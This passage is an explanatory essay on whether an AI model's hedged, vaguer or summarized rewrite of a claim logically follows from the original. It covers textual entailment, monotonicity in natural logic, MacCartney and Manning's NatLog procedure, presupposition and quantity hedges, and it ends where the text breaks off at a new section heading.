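# Checking whether AI hedges and generalizations follow from the original claim

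## What it means for a rewritten claim to preserve truth

Language models often replace a claim with a vaguer or more cautious one. This can happen when a model has low confidence in its own answer, or when a user asks it to summarize or simplify someone else's text. The source claim is the claim before the change, and the rewrite is the claim that replaces it. A vaguer rewrite is the careful choice only if the source claim entails it, and vagueness is a poor guide to whether it does.

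Take the claim that Amelia Earhart was born on July 24, 1897, and three candidates to replace it:

- Amelia Earhart was born in 1897.
- Amelia Earhart was born in the first half of 1897.
- Amelia Earhart was an American aviator.

The first follows from the source claim. The second is far less specific, covering six months rather than a single day, but it contradicts the source because July 24 falls in the second half of the year. The third is true, and most people would accept it more readily than the date, but it has nothing to do with when Earhart was born, so someone who knew only her birthday would have no reason to believe it.

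### Entailment and textual entailment

A source claim entails a rewrite if the rewrite is true in every situation where the source claim is true, including situations that never happened. One can therefore test for entailment by looking for a counterexample, however far-fetched. "Earhart was born on July 24, 1897" entails "Earhart was born in 1897" because the first can't be true while the second is false. It doesn't entail "Earhart became a pilot" because she could have been born on that day and become a dentist instead.

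Philosophers call such situations possible worlds. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) uses them in a method for softening model answers. A claim commits the speaker to a set of possible worlds, and a less precise claim commits the speaker to a larger set. One claim entails another when every world in the first claim's set is also in the second's. Every world in which Earhart was born on July 24, 1897, for example, is also one in which she was born in 1897. Refusing to answer is the least precise response, since it rules out no worlds.

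Under the strict definition, a rewrite that is true in every situation always passes the test, even though it gives no information. For example, "Earhart either was or was not born in 1897" follows from any claim, including claims that have nothing to do with her.

Language technology mostly works with a looser relation called textual entailment. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini ran the first public contest in recognizing it, under the European research network PASCAL, and described the task in the *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). Programs had to decide, for each pair of short texts, whether a person would typically infer the second from the first. *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues, 2007) gave the definition its lasting form, in which the first text entails the second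 if a person with ordinary command of the language and ordinary background knowledge can infer that the second is "most likely true".

That third contest also tried out a three-way decision, which separated texts that contradict each other from texts that leave a question open. *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* (2025) dates the established three-way task, now usually called natural language inference (NLI), to 2008. Its labels are entailment (given the first text, the second is true), contradiction (the second is false) and neutral (neither). The three Earhart rewrites illustrate them in that order. Much of the data behind modern NLI systems came from crowd workers. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) describes how these workers saw one sentence and wrote three more, one for each label. The labels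 therefore reflect what ordinary people thought followed from the first sentence.

The two definitions give different answers in several kinds of cases, including ones involving dates. An example in the first contest described a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal. The PASCAL organizers accepted the inference that he died in 1993. They granted that he could in theory have been badly wounded in the shooting and died in 1994, but they counted very probable inferences as true.

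Readers also infer things that a writer only suggests. From "Most of the passengers survived", people conclude that some died, although the sentence would still be true if everyone had lived. Korman, Mack and colleagues, in *Defining Textual Entailment*, accept that pair as a textual entailment. They also cite a logically valid inference that was rejected. Guidelines for the fifth contest held that "30 people were killed" does not entail "27 people died", presumably because readers take 27 to mean only 27, even though thirty deaths include twenty-seven. So textual entailment is looser than strict entailment in most respects, but it also excludes some logically sound inferences, including ones that people rely on when they soften numbers.

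Some inferences depend on background knowledge. From "There are Algerians in Paris" nearly everyone infers that there are Algerians in France. Strictly, this does not follow, because Paris could come to belong to another country. It does follow if "Paris is in France" is added to the source claim as a premise. Textual entailment relies on the reader to supply that premise, so the verdict depends on who is reading. Korman and colleagues therefore define textual entailment relative to a group of readers. They give the example of "Ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green" and "FeSO4·7H2O is green". A chemist would readily infer either sentence from the other, but most other people could not.

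Background knowledge still has to be limited. Most people know that Earhart was an aviator, and if a checker could draw on that fact, the third rewrite would "follow" from any sentence, including one that gives her birthday. Korman and colleagues therefore require the reader to draw the inference from what the first text asserts. They also drop the words "most probably" and require that a typical reader be justified in inferring the second text outright. Someone who reads that John entered a raffle with a million tickets will think it overwhelmingly likely that he lost, but the text leaves open who won.

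*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) raises a more basic objection to definitions that appeal to what people typically infer. It calls them "entailment by democracy", reasonable for studying how people use language but no basis for judging whether an inference is correct. That seems right, so a rewrite meant to be safe should meet the strict definition, which guarantees that the rewrite is true if the original claim and any stated background premises are true. Most automated checkers, however, learned to predict inferences that fit the looser definition.

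### Why entailment helps a model that is unsure

In February 2023, a demonstration of Google's chatbot Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. The first such pictures had been taken nearly two decades earlier, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost roughly $100 billion in market value. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) observe in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* that an unsure model could have written "JWST has taken pictures of exoplanets" and been right. This less specific claim follows from Bard's claim, and it is true even though Bard's was false.

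This is the whole attraction of generalizing under doubt, and it has a simple mathematical form. Write *s* for the source claim and *g* for the rewrite. If *s* entails *g*, then *g* is true in every situation where *s* is true, and perhaps in some others as well. Its probability is therefore that of *s* plus whatever the other situations contribute:

P(g) = P(s) + P(g and not s), so P(g) ≥ P(s).

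Suppose a model gives its exact date for Earhart's birth a probability of 0.4, the year 0.7 and the decade 0.9. By these numbers, the probability that the date is wrong but the year is right is 0.3 (0.7 − 0.4). The date is wrong with probability 0.6, and in those cases the year is still right half the time (0.3 out of 0.6) and the decade five sixths of the time (0.5 out of 0.6).

| Claim | Probability | Probability if the exact date is wrong |
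|---|---|---|
| born on July 24, 1897 | 0.4 | 0 |
| born in 1897 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| born in the 1890s | 0.9 | 0.83 |

A model required to have at least 85 percent confidence in each claim would replace the year with the decade. If the threshold were 60 percent, it could keep the year.

The inequality rules out certain combinations of probabilities. If a model reports 0.4 for the date and 0.3 for the year, we can tell that at least one of the figures is wrong without looking up Earhart. The inequality doesn't determine how much more probable a rewrite is than the original, and it doesn't make the model's numbers accurate. A model that is wildly overconfident about the date may be just as overconfident about the year.

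An uncertain background premise weakens the guarantee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives the general theorem, which Patrick Suppes first proved in 1966: in a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the premises' uncertainties. With one premise, this is the inequality above. If a student is 80 percent sure that ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green and 90 percent sure that FeSO4·7H2O is the same substance, the theorem guarantees only 70 percent confidence that FeSO4·7H2O is green.

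The converse of the inequality fails because a rewrite can be more probable than the source claim without following from it, as with the aviator sentence. Similarly, John will almost certainly lose the raffle, but that does not follow from his having bought a ticket. So a rise in confidence cannot show that a rewrite generalizes the source, since the rewrite may be about a different subject on which the model is more confident.

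Real rewrites drift in this way. Jiang and colleagues trained a model to rewrite claims at different levels of required confidence. Given "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994", it produced "born in the year 1994" at a middle level, which follows from the original. At a higher level it produced "born on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate". That may be true, since most days of the year might qualify, but it does not follow, because the source claim gives no information about how common births are on May 8. Even the Webb example has a slip of this kind. The second version that Goren and colleagues offer as safe, "JWST has contributed important exoplanet discoveries", does not follow, because a telescope can take the first picture of a planet that astronomers had already discovered by other means.

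### Four questions about one rewrite

There are four separate questions to ask about a rewritten claim: whether the source claim entails it, whether it is true, whether the available evidence supports it, and whether it still tells the reader anything. People who evaluate rewrites often answer one of these questions as if it settled another, but the answers can differ.

A claim can entail another even when both are false. Korman and colleagues give the example "The moon is made of green cheese", which entails "The moon is made of cheese". A rewrite can also be true without being entailed by the source, as with the aviator sentence discussed earlier. If the source is true and entails the rewrite, the rewrite is true. But when a model softens a doubtful answer, the source may be false, so entailment guarantees only that the rewrite is at least as probable as the source.

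Support is a relation between the rewrite and a body of evidence, and it need not involve the source claim. It also comes in degrees, and a supported claim can be false. A thousand white swans give some support to the false conclusion that all swans are white. A true claim can also lack support because nobody recorded it where the checker looked. Goren and colleagues count a claim as correct when an automated agent finds evidence for it on Wikipedia, and as unsupported when the agent finds either a refutation or nothing. This is a sensible way to score thousands of claims, but the resulting accuracy figure measures support. It indicates truth only as far as Wikipedia is complete and the agent reads it properly, and it does not measure whether the source claim entails the rewrite.

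The last question keeps the other three honest, because a model could pass them all by saying almost nothing. Goren and colleagues measure information by asking how far a claim narrows down the possibilities. For "Alan Turing was born in London" they count the people in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and then the people in it who were born in London. The score is

I = 1 − log(number who fit the description) / log(number of all people).

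"Born in London" fits 20,313 of 12,352,844 people and scores about 0.39. "Born in England" fits 135,340 and scores about 0.28, and "is a person" fits everyone and scores zero. The measure is applied to each claim by itself, so a rewrite can keep a high score while asserting something quite different. "Born in London" scores 0.39 whether or not the person was born there, and whether or not the source claim mentioned London.

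### Two senses of "generalize"

Generalizing a claim can mean making it less specific, as when a year replaces a date. The new claim is weaker, meaning it is true in more situations, so it is at least as probable as the original. But generalizing can also mean extending a claim from a sample to a whole population, which makes it stronger. "All swans are white" covers more swans than "The first thousand swans I saw were white", but it is true in fewer situations, so it can't be more probable. A single black swan outside the first thousand would make it false, while the original would still be true.

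A rewrite is a generalization, in the sense that matters for caution, only if it makes the claim weaker. A rewrite that makes the claim stronger is an overgeneralization, because it applies a finding to more cases than the source does. Deleting a detail can do either, even though the result sounds more general in both cases. Deleting "July" from "Earhart was born in July 1897" weakens the claim, while deleting "in the trial" from "All the patients in the trial recovered" makes it much stronger. The effect depends on where the deleted words stood in the sentence, a property that logicians call monotonicity.

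### A model's own answer and another person's text

When a model softens its own answer, the original claim is only a draft, and the aim is a true and useful reply. Replacing a wrong date with the right one improves the reply, even though the right date does not follow from the wrong one. The new claim doesn't have to follow from the original, but if it doesn't, it is not guaranteed to be at least as likely to be true as the original, so it needs to be checked from scratch.

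When a model rewrites someone else's text, the rewrite should be judged against the source claim, whether or not that claim is true. A summary that corrects a mistaken report without saying so misrepresents the report. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiology report that noted increased empty space behind a patient's breastbone and named chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) as one possible explanation among others. When asked for a paraphrase, the language model Qwen3 attributed the space to COPD. The patient may well have had COPD, but the radiologist had not said so, and a doctor who relied on the paraphrase might start treating the wrong disease.

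Entailment is also not enough in this second setting. Suppose a paper concludes that X causes Y and a summary reports that X may cause Y. On some readings of "may", the summary follows from the paper, but it still makes the researchers seem less sure than they were. Belem and colleagues count both losses and gains in expressed certainty as distortions, and they assess this separately from whether the claim is true.

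## How sentence structure decides whether a more general claim follows

Replacing a term with a broader one can weaken a claim or strengthen it. "Ada owns a poodle" entails "Ada owns a dog", but "Ada doesn't own a poodle" does not entail "Ada doesn't own a dog". The noun changes in the same way in both pairs, so the difference must come from the rest of the sentence.

Natural logic is a method for deriving such entailments from the wording and structure of sentences, without first translating them into a formal language. In *A Brief History of Natural Logic*, van Benthem (2007) traces its core to Aristotle and to medieval rules for when a reasoner may substitute a weaker or a stronger term. He rejects as "historically quite false" the story, once taught in logic courses, that these older theories could not explain why "All horses are animals" entails "All horse tails are animal tails", an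 example from the nineteenth-century logician Augustus De Morgan. In the 1980s van Benthem rebuilt the old rules on a modern theory of grammar, and in 1991 Víctor Sánchez Valencia developed them into a system of proof, the monotonicity calculus.

The method suits checking rewrites because a rewrite often keeps most of the source claim's words. To judge a change from "poodle" to "dog", a checker needs to know how the two nouns are related and how the surrounding words affect that relation, but it doesn't need a full account of the sentence's meaning.

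### Upward-monotone, downward-monotone and non-monotone contexts

A context is a sentence with a gap in it, such as "Ada owns a ___". Write C[A] for the sentence that results from putting the term A in the gap of context C. Write A ≤ B if B applies to everything that A applies to, so that poodle ≤ dog. Icard and Moss (2014), in *Recent Progress on Monotonicity*, define monotonicity for functions in general. Applied to sentences, their definitions come to this:

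- C is upward-monotone if C[A] entails C[B] whenever A ≤ B.
- C is downward-monotone if C[B] entails C[A] whenever A ≤ B.
- C is non-monotone if it is neither.

Icard and Moss compare this with arithmetic. Adding seven to each of two numbers keeps them in order, and changing their signs reverses the order: 3 is less than 4, but −4 is less than −3. Taking absolute values may do either, depending on the numbers. Similarly, a broader term gives a weaker sentence in an upward-monotone context and a stronger one in a downward-monotone context. In a non-monotone context, neither result is guaranteed, although one may hold for a particular pair of terms.

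Quantifiers such as "all" and "most" create two contexts, one for the noun and one for the predicate. The table uses Icard and Moss's classification. For each quantifier, the last column gives a rewrite that follows from the original sentence, such as "All dogs barked" or "Some dogs barked".

| Quantifier | Noun | Predicate | A rewrite that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | downward | upward | All poodles made a noise |
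| some | upward | upward | Some animals made a noise |
| no | downward | downward | No poodles barked loudly |
| most | non-monotone | upward | Most dogs made a noise |
| at least three | upward | upward | At least three animals made a noise |
| at most three | downward | downward | At most three poodles barked loudly |
| exactly three | non-monotone | non-monotone | None by changing either term alone |

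Deleting "in the trial" from "All the patients in the trial recovered" makes the claim much stronger because it broadens the noun, and the noun after "all" is in a downward-monotone context (shown in the row for "all"). Deleting a detail from the predicate would have been safe, because "All the patients recovered within a week" entails "All the patients recovered".

"Most" needs more care because it compares two numbers. "Most dogs barked" means that more dogs barked than didn't. If six of the ten dogs in a shelter barked and none of its thirty cats did, then most of the dogs barked, but most of the animals didn't. A narrower noun can also make the claim false, since the four silent dogs may include every poodle in the shelter.

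Many other expressions affect the terms around them:

| Expression | Part that changes | Direction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | what it negates | downward | "Ada doesn't own a dog" entails "Ada doesn't own a poodle" |
| if | the condition | downward | "If my cat eats a rodent, he'll be sick" entails "If my cat eats a rat, he'll be sick" |
| without | what is missing | downward | "without a doubt" entails "without a reasonable doubt" |
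| only | the predicate | non-monotone | "Only Jones is a farmer" does not entail "Only Jones is a landowner" |
| superlatives | the group compared | non-monotone | "the tallest building in Asia" does not entail "the tallest building" |
| first | the group put in order | non-monotone | "our first Black president" does not entail "our first president" |

The row for "if" fits conditionals that hold without exception, but everyday conditionals often leave exceptions unstated. You can reasonably say "If you strike this match, it will light" about a dry match, but few people would conclude that it will light if you soak it before striking it. Modal words such as "may" and generic sentences such as "Dogs bark" also need their own rules.

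A context can be downward-monotone without containing an obvious negative. *Natural logic and textual inference* (MacCartney, 2014) lists "avoids", "denies" and "rarely" among the words that create such contexts. A cat that avoids eating rodents avoids eating rats, but one that avoids eating rats may still eat mice.

Words such as "any" and "ever" are a rough clue to downward-monotone contexts because they appear mostly there. This is why "No one found any evidence" sounds fine and "Everyone found any evidence" does not. Icard and Moss describe a program that searched for expressions that often occur alongside such words. It was right about 80 percent of the time, and many of the expressions it found were missing from earlier lists. The clue isn't conclusive, because "any" also appears in questions, and "ever" is common after superlatives ("the best film I have ever seen"), which fail the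 strict definition of downward monotonicity.

### Three generalizations that fail

Antoine de Saint-Exupéry was born in Lyon, so "He was not born in Paris" is true, but "He was not born in France" is false. France is the vaguer location, but ruling out a whole country is a stronger claim than ruling out one of its cities. A writer can weaken "He was not born in Paris" by ruling out a smaller area, as in "He was not born in Montmartre", a district of Paris, or by adding a condition, as in "He was not born in Paris in the winter". Both rewrites sound more specific than the original, and both follow from it.

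Suppose exactly three dogs and one cat live in a shelter. "Exactly three dogs live there" is true, but "Exactly three animals live there" is false. "Exactly three" means at least three and at most three. When "dogs" is changed to "animals", the lower limit still holds because the three dogs are animals, but the upper limit may not because other animals may live there too. A safe rewrite is therefore "At least three animals live there", which keeps only the lower limit.

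In 2014, Maryam Mirzakhani became the first woman to win the Fields Medal. She was not the first woman to win a mathematics prize, since Sofia Kovalevskaya had won the Prix Bordin of the French Academy of Sciences in 1888. Like "exactly three", "first" combines two claims, here that Mirzakhani won the medal and that no woman won it before her. Replacing "the Fields Medal" with "a mathematics prize" weakens the claim about Mirzakhani but extends the claim about earlier women to every mathematics prize. "Mirzakhani won a mathematics prize" follows because it keeps only the claim about her. A writer who wants to keep the claim about earlier women can use "No woman won the Fields Medal before Mirzakhani".

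A model that replaces an uncertain name with a broader category to make a claim less specific could easily make the claim stronger. For example, changing "the oldest university in Portugal" to "the oldest university in Europe" produces a stronger claim.

Place names can cause a different problem. "In Paris" is narrower than "in France", because whatever happens in Paris happens in France. But Paris is a part of France, not a kind of France, so "Paris has two million inhabitants" does not entail "France has two million inhabitants". The rules apply only if the broader term covers everything the narrower one covers.

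### Negations inside other negations

Two reversals cancel out, so "Nobody can enter without a valid passport" entails "Nobody can enter without a passport". "Without" reverses the direction, because people without any passport are among the people without a valid one. "Nobody" reverses it again, which makes it safe to replace "valid passport" with the broader term "passport".

Van Benthem gives a rule for any depth of nesting. Mark each upward-monotone context with a plus and each downward-monotone one with a minus. Then start from the term that changes and multiply the signs of all the contexts that enclose it:

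(+)(+) = +, (+)(−) = −, (−)(−) = +

An even number of reversals gives a plus, and an odd number gives a minus. Icard and Moss add that if any enclosing context is non-monotone, the whole is too.

The calculation requires a correct reading of the sentence, because an operator such as "no" affects only the part of the sentence it applies to, called its scope. Van Benthem's example is "No mortal man can slay every dragon", which normally means that no man can kill them all. On that reading, "dragon" is in the scope of both "every" and "no", so it has a plus, and "No mortal man can slay every animal" follows (if dragons are animals). But the sentence could also mean that no man can slay any dragon at all. "Dragon" is then in the scope of "every" alone and has a minus. The more general claim, that no man can slay any animal, does not follow, because men can kill some animals, such as rabbits.

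A less contrived ambiguity appears in "Johan harmed no men and ladies", another of van Benthem's examples, where "no" may or may not cover "ladies". If it does, Johan harmed no ladies and the word is in a downward-monotone context, but otherwise he harmed some. A checker that only counts negative words will miss this difference.

### "Only", "first" and presupposition

"Only" doesn't reverse the direction of entailment the way "not" does. Hsieh points out in *On the Non-Licensing of NPIs in the Only-Focus* that "Only John ate vegetables" doesn't entail "Only John ate kale". John may have been the only person who ate vegetables, but eaten no kale.

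The usual explanation appeals to presupposition, which is what a sentence takes for granted. "Only John ate kale" presupposes that John ate kale and asserts that nobody else did. If nobody else ate vegetables, nobody else ate kale, so the assertion follows from the source claim, but the presupposition does not.

In 1999 the linguist Kai von Fintel proposed a relation that sets this difficulty aside. He named it Strawson entailment, after the philosopher Peter Strawson, who had drawn attention to presuppositions. A source claim Strawson-entails a rewrite if the rewrite is true whenever the source claim is true and the rewrite's presuppositions hold. Hoeksema, in *Polarity Items in Strawsonian Contexts*, shows the pattern by writing the presupposition out as a second premise:

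- Only Jones is a farmer.
- Jones is a sheep farmer.
- Therefore, only Jones is a sheep farmer.

Superlatives behave in the same way. If Jones is the richest farmer, and he is a sheep farmer, then he is the richest sheep farmer. So does "first". If Mirzakhani was the first woman to win the Fields Medal, and she was Iranian, then she was the first Iranian woman to win it. In all these cases, the description can safely be narrowed if the narrower description is known to fit. Strawson entailment does not allow the description to be broadened, so it does not follow that Mirzakhani was the "first woman to win a mathematics prize".

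A strict check requires stating the extra premise and verifying it like any other. A model that changed "Only John ate vegetables" to "Only John ate kale" would lead readers to believe, without support, that John ate kale. It could instead write "None of the other guests ate kale", which follows if the source claim was about a group of guests.

"Only" is therefore non-monotone under strict entailment but downward-monotone under Strawson entailment, which makes sentences containing it hard to label. In *Selection Shapes the Boundary*, Choi (2026) hand-labeled 200 sentences from NLI datasets to check a program that detects downward-monotone and non-monotone expressions. Among the sentences with "only", Choi labeled four downward and three upward. The sample is tiny and comes from a single annotator, but it shows that even someone with a written codebook can be unsure how to label the word.

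Hoeksema's own evidence suggests that linguists should not treat these constructions as one class. For example, "the first teacher who is even remotely qualified" is good English, but "the worst teacher who is remotely qualified" is not. This evidence concerns which words can occur together, but the inferences above hold whatever explains it.

"Many" is contested for a simpler reason, which is that it can mean either a large number or a large proportion. Suppose that 40 of a hospital's 50 surgeons sign a petition, and none of its other employees do, out of 4,000 in total. "Many surgeons signed" is true in either sense. If "many" means a large number, and 40 is large enough, "Many employees signed" follows. If "many" means a large proportion, "Many employees signed" is false, because only 1% of employees signed. So the noun after "many" is in an upward-monotone context on the first meaning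 and a non-monotone one on the second. Even on the first meaning, the inference is safe only if the standard for a large number stays the same when the noun changes.

### Non-monotone contexts and non-monotonic reasoning

Logicians also use a similar word, "non-monotonic", in a different sense. It describes reasoning in which new information can force someone to withdraw a conclusion without giving up any of the premises. For example, someone who sees wet grass may conclude that it rained, then withdraw that conclusion on learning that a sprinkler was on, even though the grass is still wet.

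New information cannot undo a strict entailment. "Exactly three dogs live there" entails "At least three dogs live there" whatever else we learn about the shelter, even though "exactly three" creates a non-monotone context. The inference from wet grass to rain is non-monotonic, but neither sentence contains a non-monotone context. A non-monotone context is a place in a sentence, whereas a non-monotonic inference is one that new information can undo.

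Textual entailment, by contrast, is non-monotonic. A reader might infer from a report that a cardinal was shot at Guadalajara airport that he died in 1993. If the reader then learned that he had survived until 1994, they would have to drop the inference, even though the report was still true.

### Checking a rewrite with several changes

"Stimpy is a cat" entails "Stimpy is not a poodle" because "cat" and "poodle" exclude each other. The monotonicity calculus can't explain this inference because it compares broader terms with narrower ones, and neither of these terms is broader than the other. MacCartney and Manning's *An extended model of natural logic* adds exclusion to the calculus and turns the result into a procedure for comparing whole sentences.

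They start from the ways in which two sets can overlap. Given sets x and y, something can belong to both, to x alone, to y alone or to neither. Each of these four regions may be empty or not, which gives sixteen combinations. In nine of them, x or y contains either nothing or everything. MacCartney and Manning leave those out, on the grounds that ordinary terms rarely apply to nothing or to everything. Seven relations remain:

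| Relation | Example | What it means for two sentences |
|---|---|---|
| equivalence | couch, sofa | They are true in the same situations |
| forward entailment | crow, bird | The first entails the second, but not the reverse |
| reverse entailment | European, French | The second entails the first, but not the reverse |
| negation | human, nonhuman | Exactly one of them is true |
| alternation | cat, dog | They can't both be true, but both may be false |
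| cover | animal, nonhuman | At least one is true, and both may be |
| independence | hungry, hippo | None of the above |

A rewrite follows from the source claim if the relation from the source to the rewrite is equivalence or forward entailment. It contradicts the source if the relation is negation or alternation. Under the other three relations, the source doesn't determine whether the rewrite is true.

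The assumption about empty terms lets "Every unicorn is white" entail "Some unicorn is white". This is wrong on the usual logical reading, because an "every" statement can be true even when the group has no members. A strict checker would need to know that at least one unicorn exists.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Find a series of edits that turns the source claim into the rewrite. Each edit deletes, inserts or replaces a word or phrase.
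2. Decide what relation each edit creates between the words involved, ignoring the rest of the sentence.
3. Work out how the surrounding context changes that relation. This step is called projection.
4. Join the relations from all the edits into one relation between the source claim and the rewrite.

In the second step, replacing "crow" with "bird" gives forward entailment. Deleting a modifier usually gives forward entailment too, since a red car is a car, and inserting one gives reverse entailment. But after some deletions, the shorter phrase doesn't follow from the original. Deleting "not" gives negation. Deleting "former" from "former student" gives alternation, because a former student is no longer a student. Deleting "alleged" from "alleged spy" gives independence, because an alleged spy may or may not be a spy.

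Verbs that take another verb also differ in whether they imply that the second action happened. "He was forced to sell" entails "He sold", while "He refused to fight" excludes "He fought". "He was permitted to live there" leaves open whether he ever did. Models routinely delete such verbs when they shorten a text, and the result can look like a harmless simplification even when it doesn't follow from the original.

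Projection extends the idea of monotonicity to all seven relations. "Not" swaps forward and reverse entailment, as before. It also swaps alternation and cover. For example, nobody can be both only French and only German, so everybody is either not only French or not only German. Quantifiers differ in how they treat exclusion. "Everyone was early" and "Everyone was late" can't both be true of a group with at least one member, but "Someone was early" and "Someone was late" can.

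The last step resembles following a chain of family relationships. If fish and humans exclude each other, and "nonhuman" covers everything that is not human, then every fish is nonhuman. So alternation joined with negation gives forward entailment. That join is what makes the Stimpy inference work in MacCartney and Manning's own example:

| Sentence | Edit | Relation between the words | After projection | Relation to the source claim |
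|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimpy is a cat | | | | |
| Stimpy is a dog | "cat" becomes "dog" | alternation | alternation | alternation |
| Stimpy is not a dog | insert "not" | negation | negation | forward entailment |
| Stimpy is not a poodle | "dog" becomes "poodle" | reverse entailment | forward entailment | forward entailment |

The middle sentence of the chain, "Stimpy is a dog", contradicts the source claim. This is not a problem, because it is only an intermediate step. In the last row, "poodle" is narrower than "dog", but "not" reverses the relation, so the rewrite follows.

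In one example of a rewrite that fails, a model changes the source claim "No woman won the Fields Medal before 2014" to "No woman won a mathematics prize before the 2010s", making both the prize and the date vaguer.

| Sentence | Edit | Relation between the words | After projection | Relation to the source claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No woman won the Fields Medal before 2014 | | | | |
| No woman won a mathematics prize before 2014 | broader prize | forward entailment | reverse entailment | reverse entailment |
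| No woman won a mathematics prize before the 2010s | earlier cutoff | reverse entailment | forward entailment | undetermined |

Changing the date is safe by itself. The period before the 2010s is shorter than the period before 2014, so the sentence rules out less. Changing the prize is unsafe because the sentence then rules out more. Joining reverse entailment with forward entailment doesn't determine a single relation, so the procedure treats the result as independence and correctly withholds approval. The intermediate rows show that the change of prize is the problem.

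### Where the procedure loses information

Of the 49 ways to join two of the seven relations, 32 give a definite answer and 17 leave several possibilities open. Joining alternation with alternation is one of the 17. For example, a couch is not a table and a table is not a sofa, but couches are sofas. A rose is not an orchid and an orchid is not a daisy, and roses are not daisies either.

This kind of uncertainty builds up over a series of edits. When MacCartney and Manning joined relations at random, after an average of only five joins nothing was known about how the first term related to the last. Real edits aren't random, and a long chain of forward entailments is still a forward entailment. But adding a single edit of another kind often makes it impossible to tell whether the final claim follows from the original.

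The procedure also handles only one premise at a time, and it can't show that "Not all birds fly" is equivalent to "Some birds don't fly". There is also no proof that it never goes wrong. The order of the edits can affect the result. MacCartney and Manning knew of no ordinary sentences for which different orders gave incompatible answers, but they could not rule them out.

MacCartney and Manning also built a program, NatLog, to carry out the procedure. In *Modeling Semantic Containment and Exclusion in Natural Language Inference* (2008), they tested it on 183 problems from FraCaS, a collection of 346 textbook-style problems that a research consortium wrote in the 1990s. They left out problems with several premises and a few without a clear answer. On the three-way task, NatLog got 70 percent right, compared with 60 percent for their earlier system and 56 percent for always choosing the most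 common answer.

NatLog's accuracy varied widely by type of problem. It solved 43 of the 44 problems about quantifiers, and the one it missed depends on whether "many" refers to a number or a proportion. It solved only 24 percent of the problems about ellipsis, in which a sentence leaves out words that the reader must supply, because it had no way to represent the missing words.

NatLog's mistakes were mostly on the cautious side. It judged that 75 conclusions followed, and 67 of them did, but it missed 35 of the 102 that followed. Cautious mistakes are preferable when checking rewrites, because misleading readers with a wrongly approved rewrite is worse than wasting some effort on a wrongly rejected one.

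The results show that the rules work on short, tidy sentences, but not how well a program could apply them to new text. MacCartney and Manning acknowledged that they designed NatLog with FraCaS in mind. People had also corrected how words were matched between each premise and its conclusion, so the test largely skipped the procedure's first step, finding the edits.

NatLog did much worse on news text. The premises in the test set of the third PASCAL contest averaged 35 words, compared with 11 in FraCaS. NatLog classified 59 percent of the pairs correctly, while guessing would have scored about 50. Of the pairs it labeled as entailments, 70 percent were correct, but it found only 36 percent of the actual entailments. Combining it with a system that used broader, less exact matching raised that system's accuracy from 60.5 to 64.5 percent.

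MacCartney later wrote that NatLog's typical error occurs when a conclusion follows but takes more than five edits to reach, and NatLog gets one or two of them wrong. In one case, Hugo Chávez was "Venezuela's populist president" in the premise, and the conclusion was that he "acts as Venezuela's president". NatLog treated "acts as" as new information and rejected the conclusion because of that one edit.

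Other inferences don't break down into word-by-word edits. "Eve was let go" entails "Eve lost her job" if "let go" has its usual meaning when talking about employment, but a program has to recognize the idiom as a whole. MacCartney and Manning also list "The sink overflowed" and "The floor got wet" as an inference beyond NatLog's reach, because it requires common sense about sinks. NatLog would be right to reject that one by the strict definition, since the water might have run into a bucket. Later fact-checking programs based on natural logic use language models for more of this work. These models can handle more idioms and common-sense inferences, but they don't always apply the rules correctly.

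## Which hedges follow from the plain claim

A hedge is a word or phrase, such as "may", "probably" or "some", that lowers the commitment of a claim. Adding one doesn't always weaken the claim, because the plain version doesn't always entail the hedged one. Suppose someone rolls a fair die under a cup and it lands on six. "It landed on six" is true, but "It probably landed on six" is false for anyone who can't see under the cup, because the chance of a six is only one in six.

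Hedges on quantities are the easiest to check, because they concern the same facts as the plain claim. "Might" and "probably" also depend on what somebody knows, and "researchers say" depends on what somebody has said. Below, *c* stands for the plain claim.

### "Some", "about" and "often"

"All the patients recovered" entails "Some of the patients recovered", as long as there was at least one patient. But changing "all" to "some" can still mislead, because most readers will conclude that other patients did not recover. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people make such inferences because they assume speakers cooperate. A cooperative speaker who knew that all the patients had recovered would have said so, so "some" suggests "not all". Linguists call this a scalar implicature, because "some", "most" and "all" form a scale from weaker to stronger. Readers of "Most of the passengers survived"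 conclude that some died for the same reason.

A speaker can cancel an implicature, but not an entailment, without contradiction. For example, "Some of the patients recovered" suggests that not all of them did, but a speaker can add "and in fact all of them did". A summary that changes "all" to "some" therefore passes the strict test, but it may lead readers to believe falsely that some patients did not recover. "At least some of the patients recovered" is safer because it openly allows that all of them did.

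"Exactly 50 people attended" entails "About 50 people attended", although the rewrite suggests that nobody counted. "Exactly 47 people attended" entails it only if "about" allows an error of three. Some linguists hold that "50 people attended", without "exactly", literally means that at least 50 did. On that reading, the sentence would be true of a crowd of 80, so "about 50" would not follow.

Rounding a limit is safe in only one direction. "Fewer than 47 people attended" entails "Fewer than 50 people attended", but "More than 47 people attended" does not entail "More than 50 people attended".

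"Often", like "many", can mean a large proportion or a large number. A train that runs twice a year and is always late is often late only in the first sense. "Tends to" describes a pattern that extends beyond the observed cases. A train that was late every day last week may not tend to be late, since a week of track repairs could explain the delays. Changing "The drug reduced pain in the trial" to "The drug tends to reduce pain" adds a cautious phrase but extends the claim to patients outside the trial.

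### Whose information decides whether something might be true

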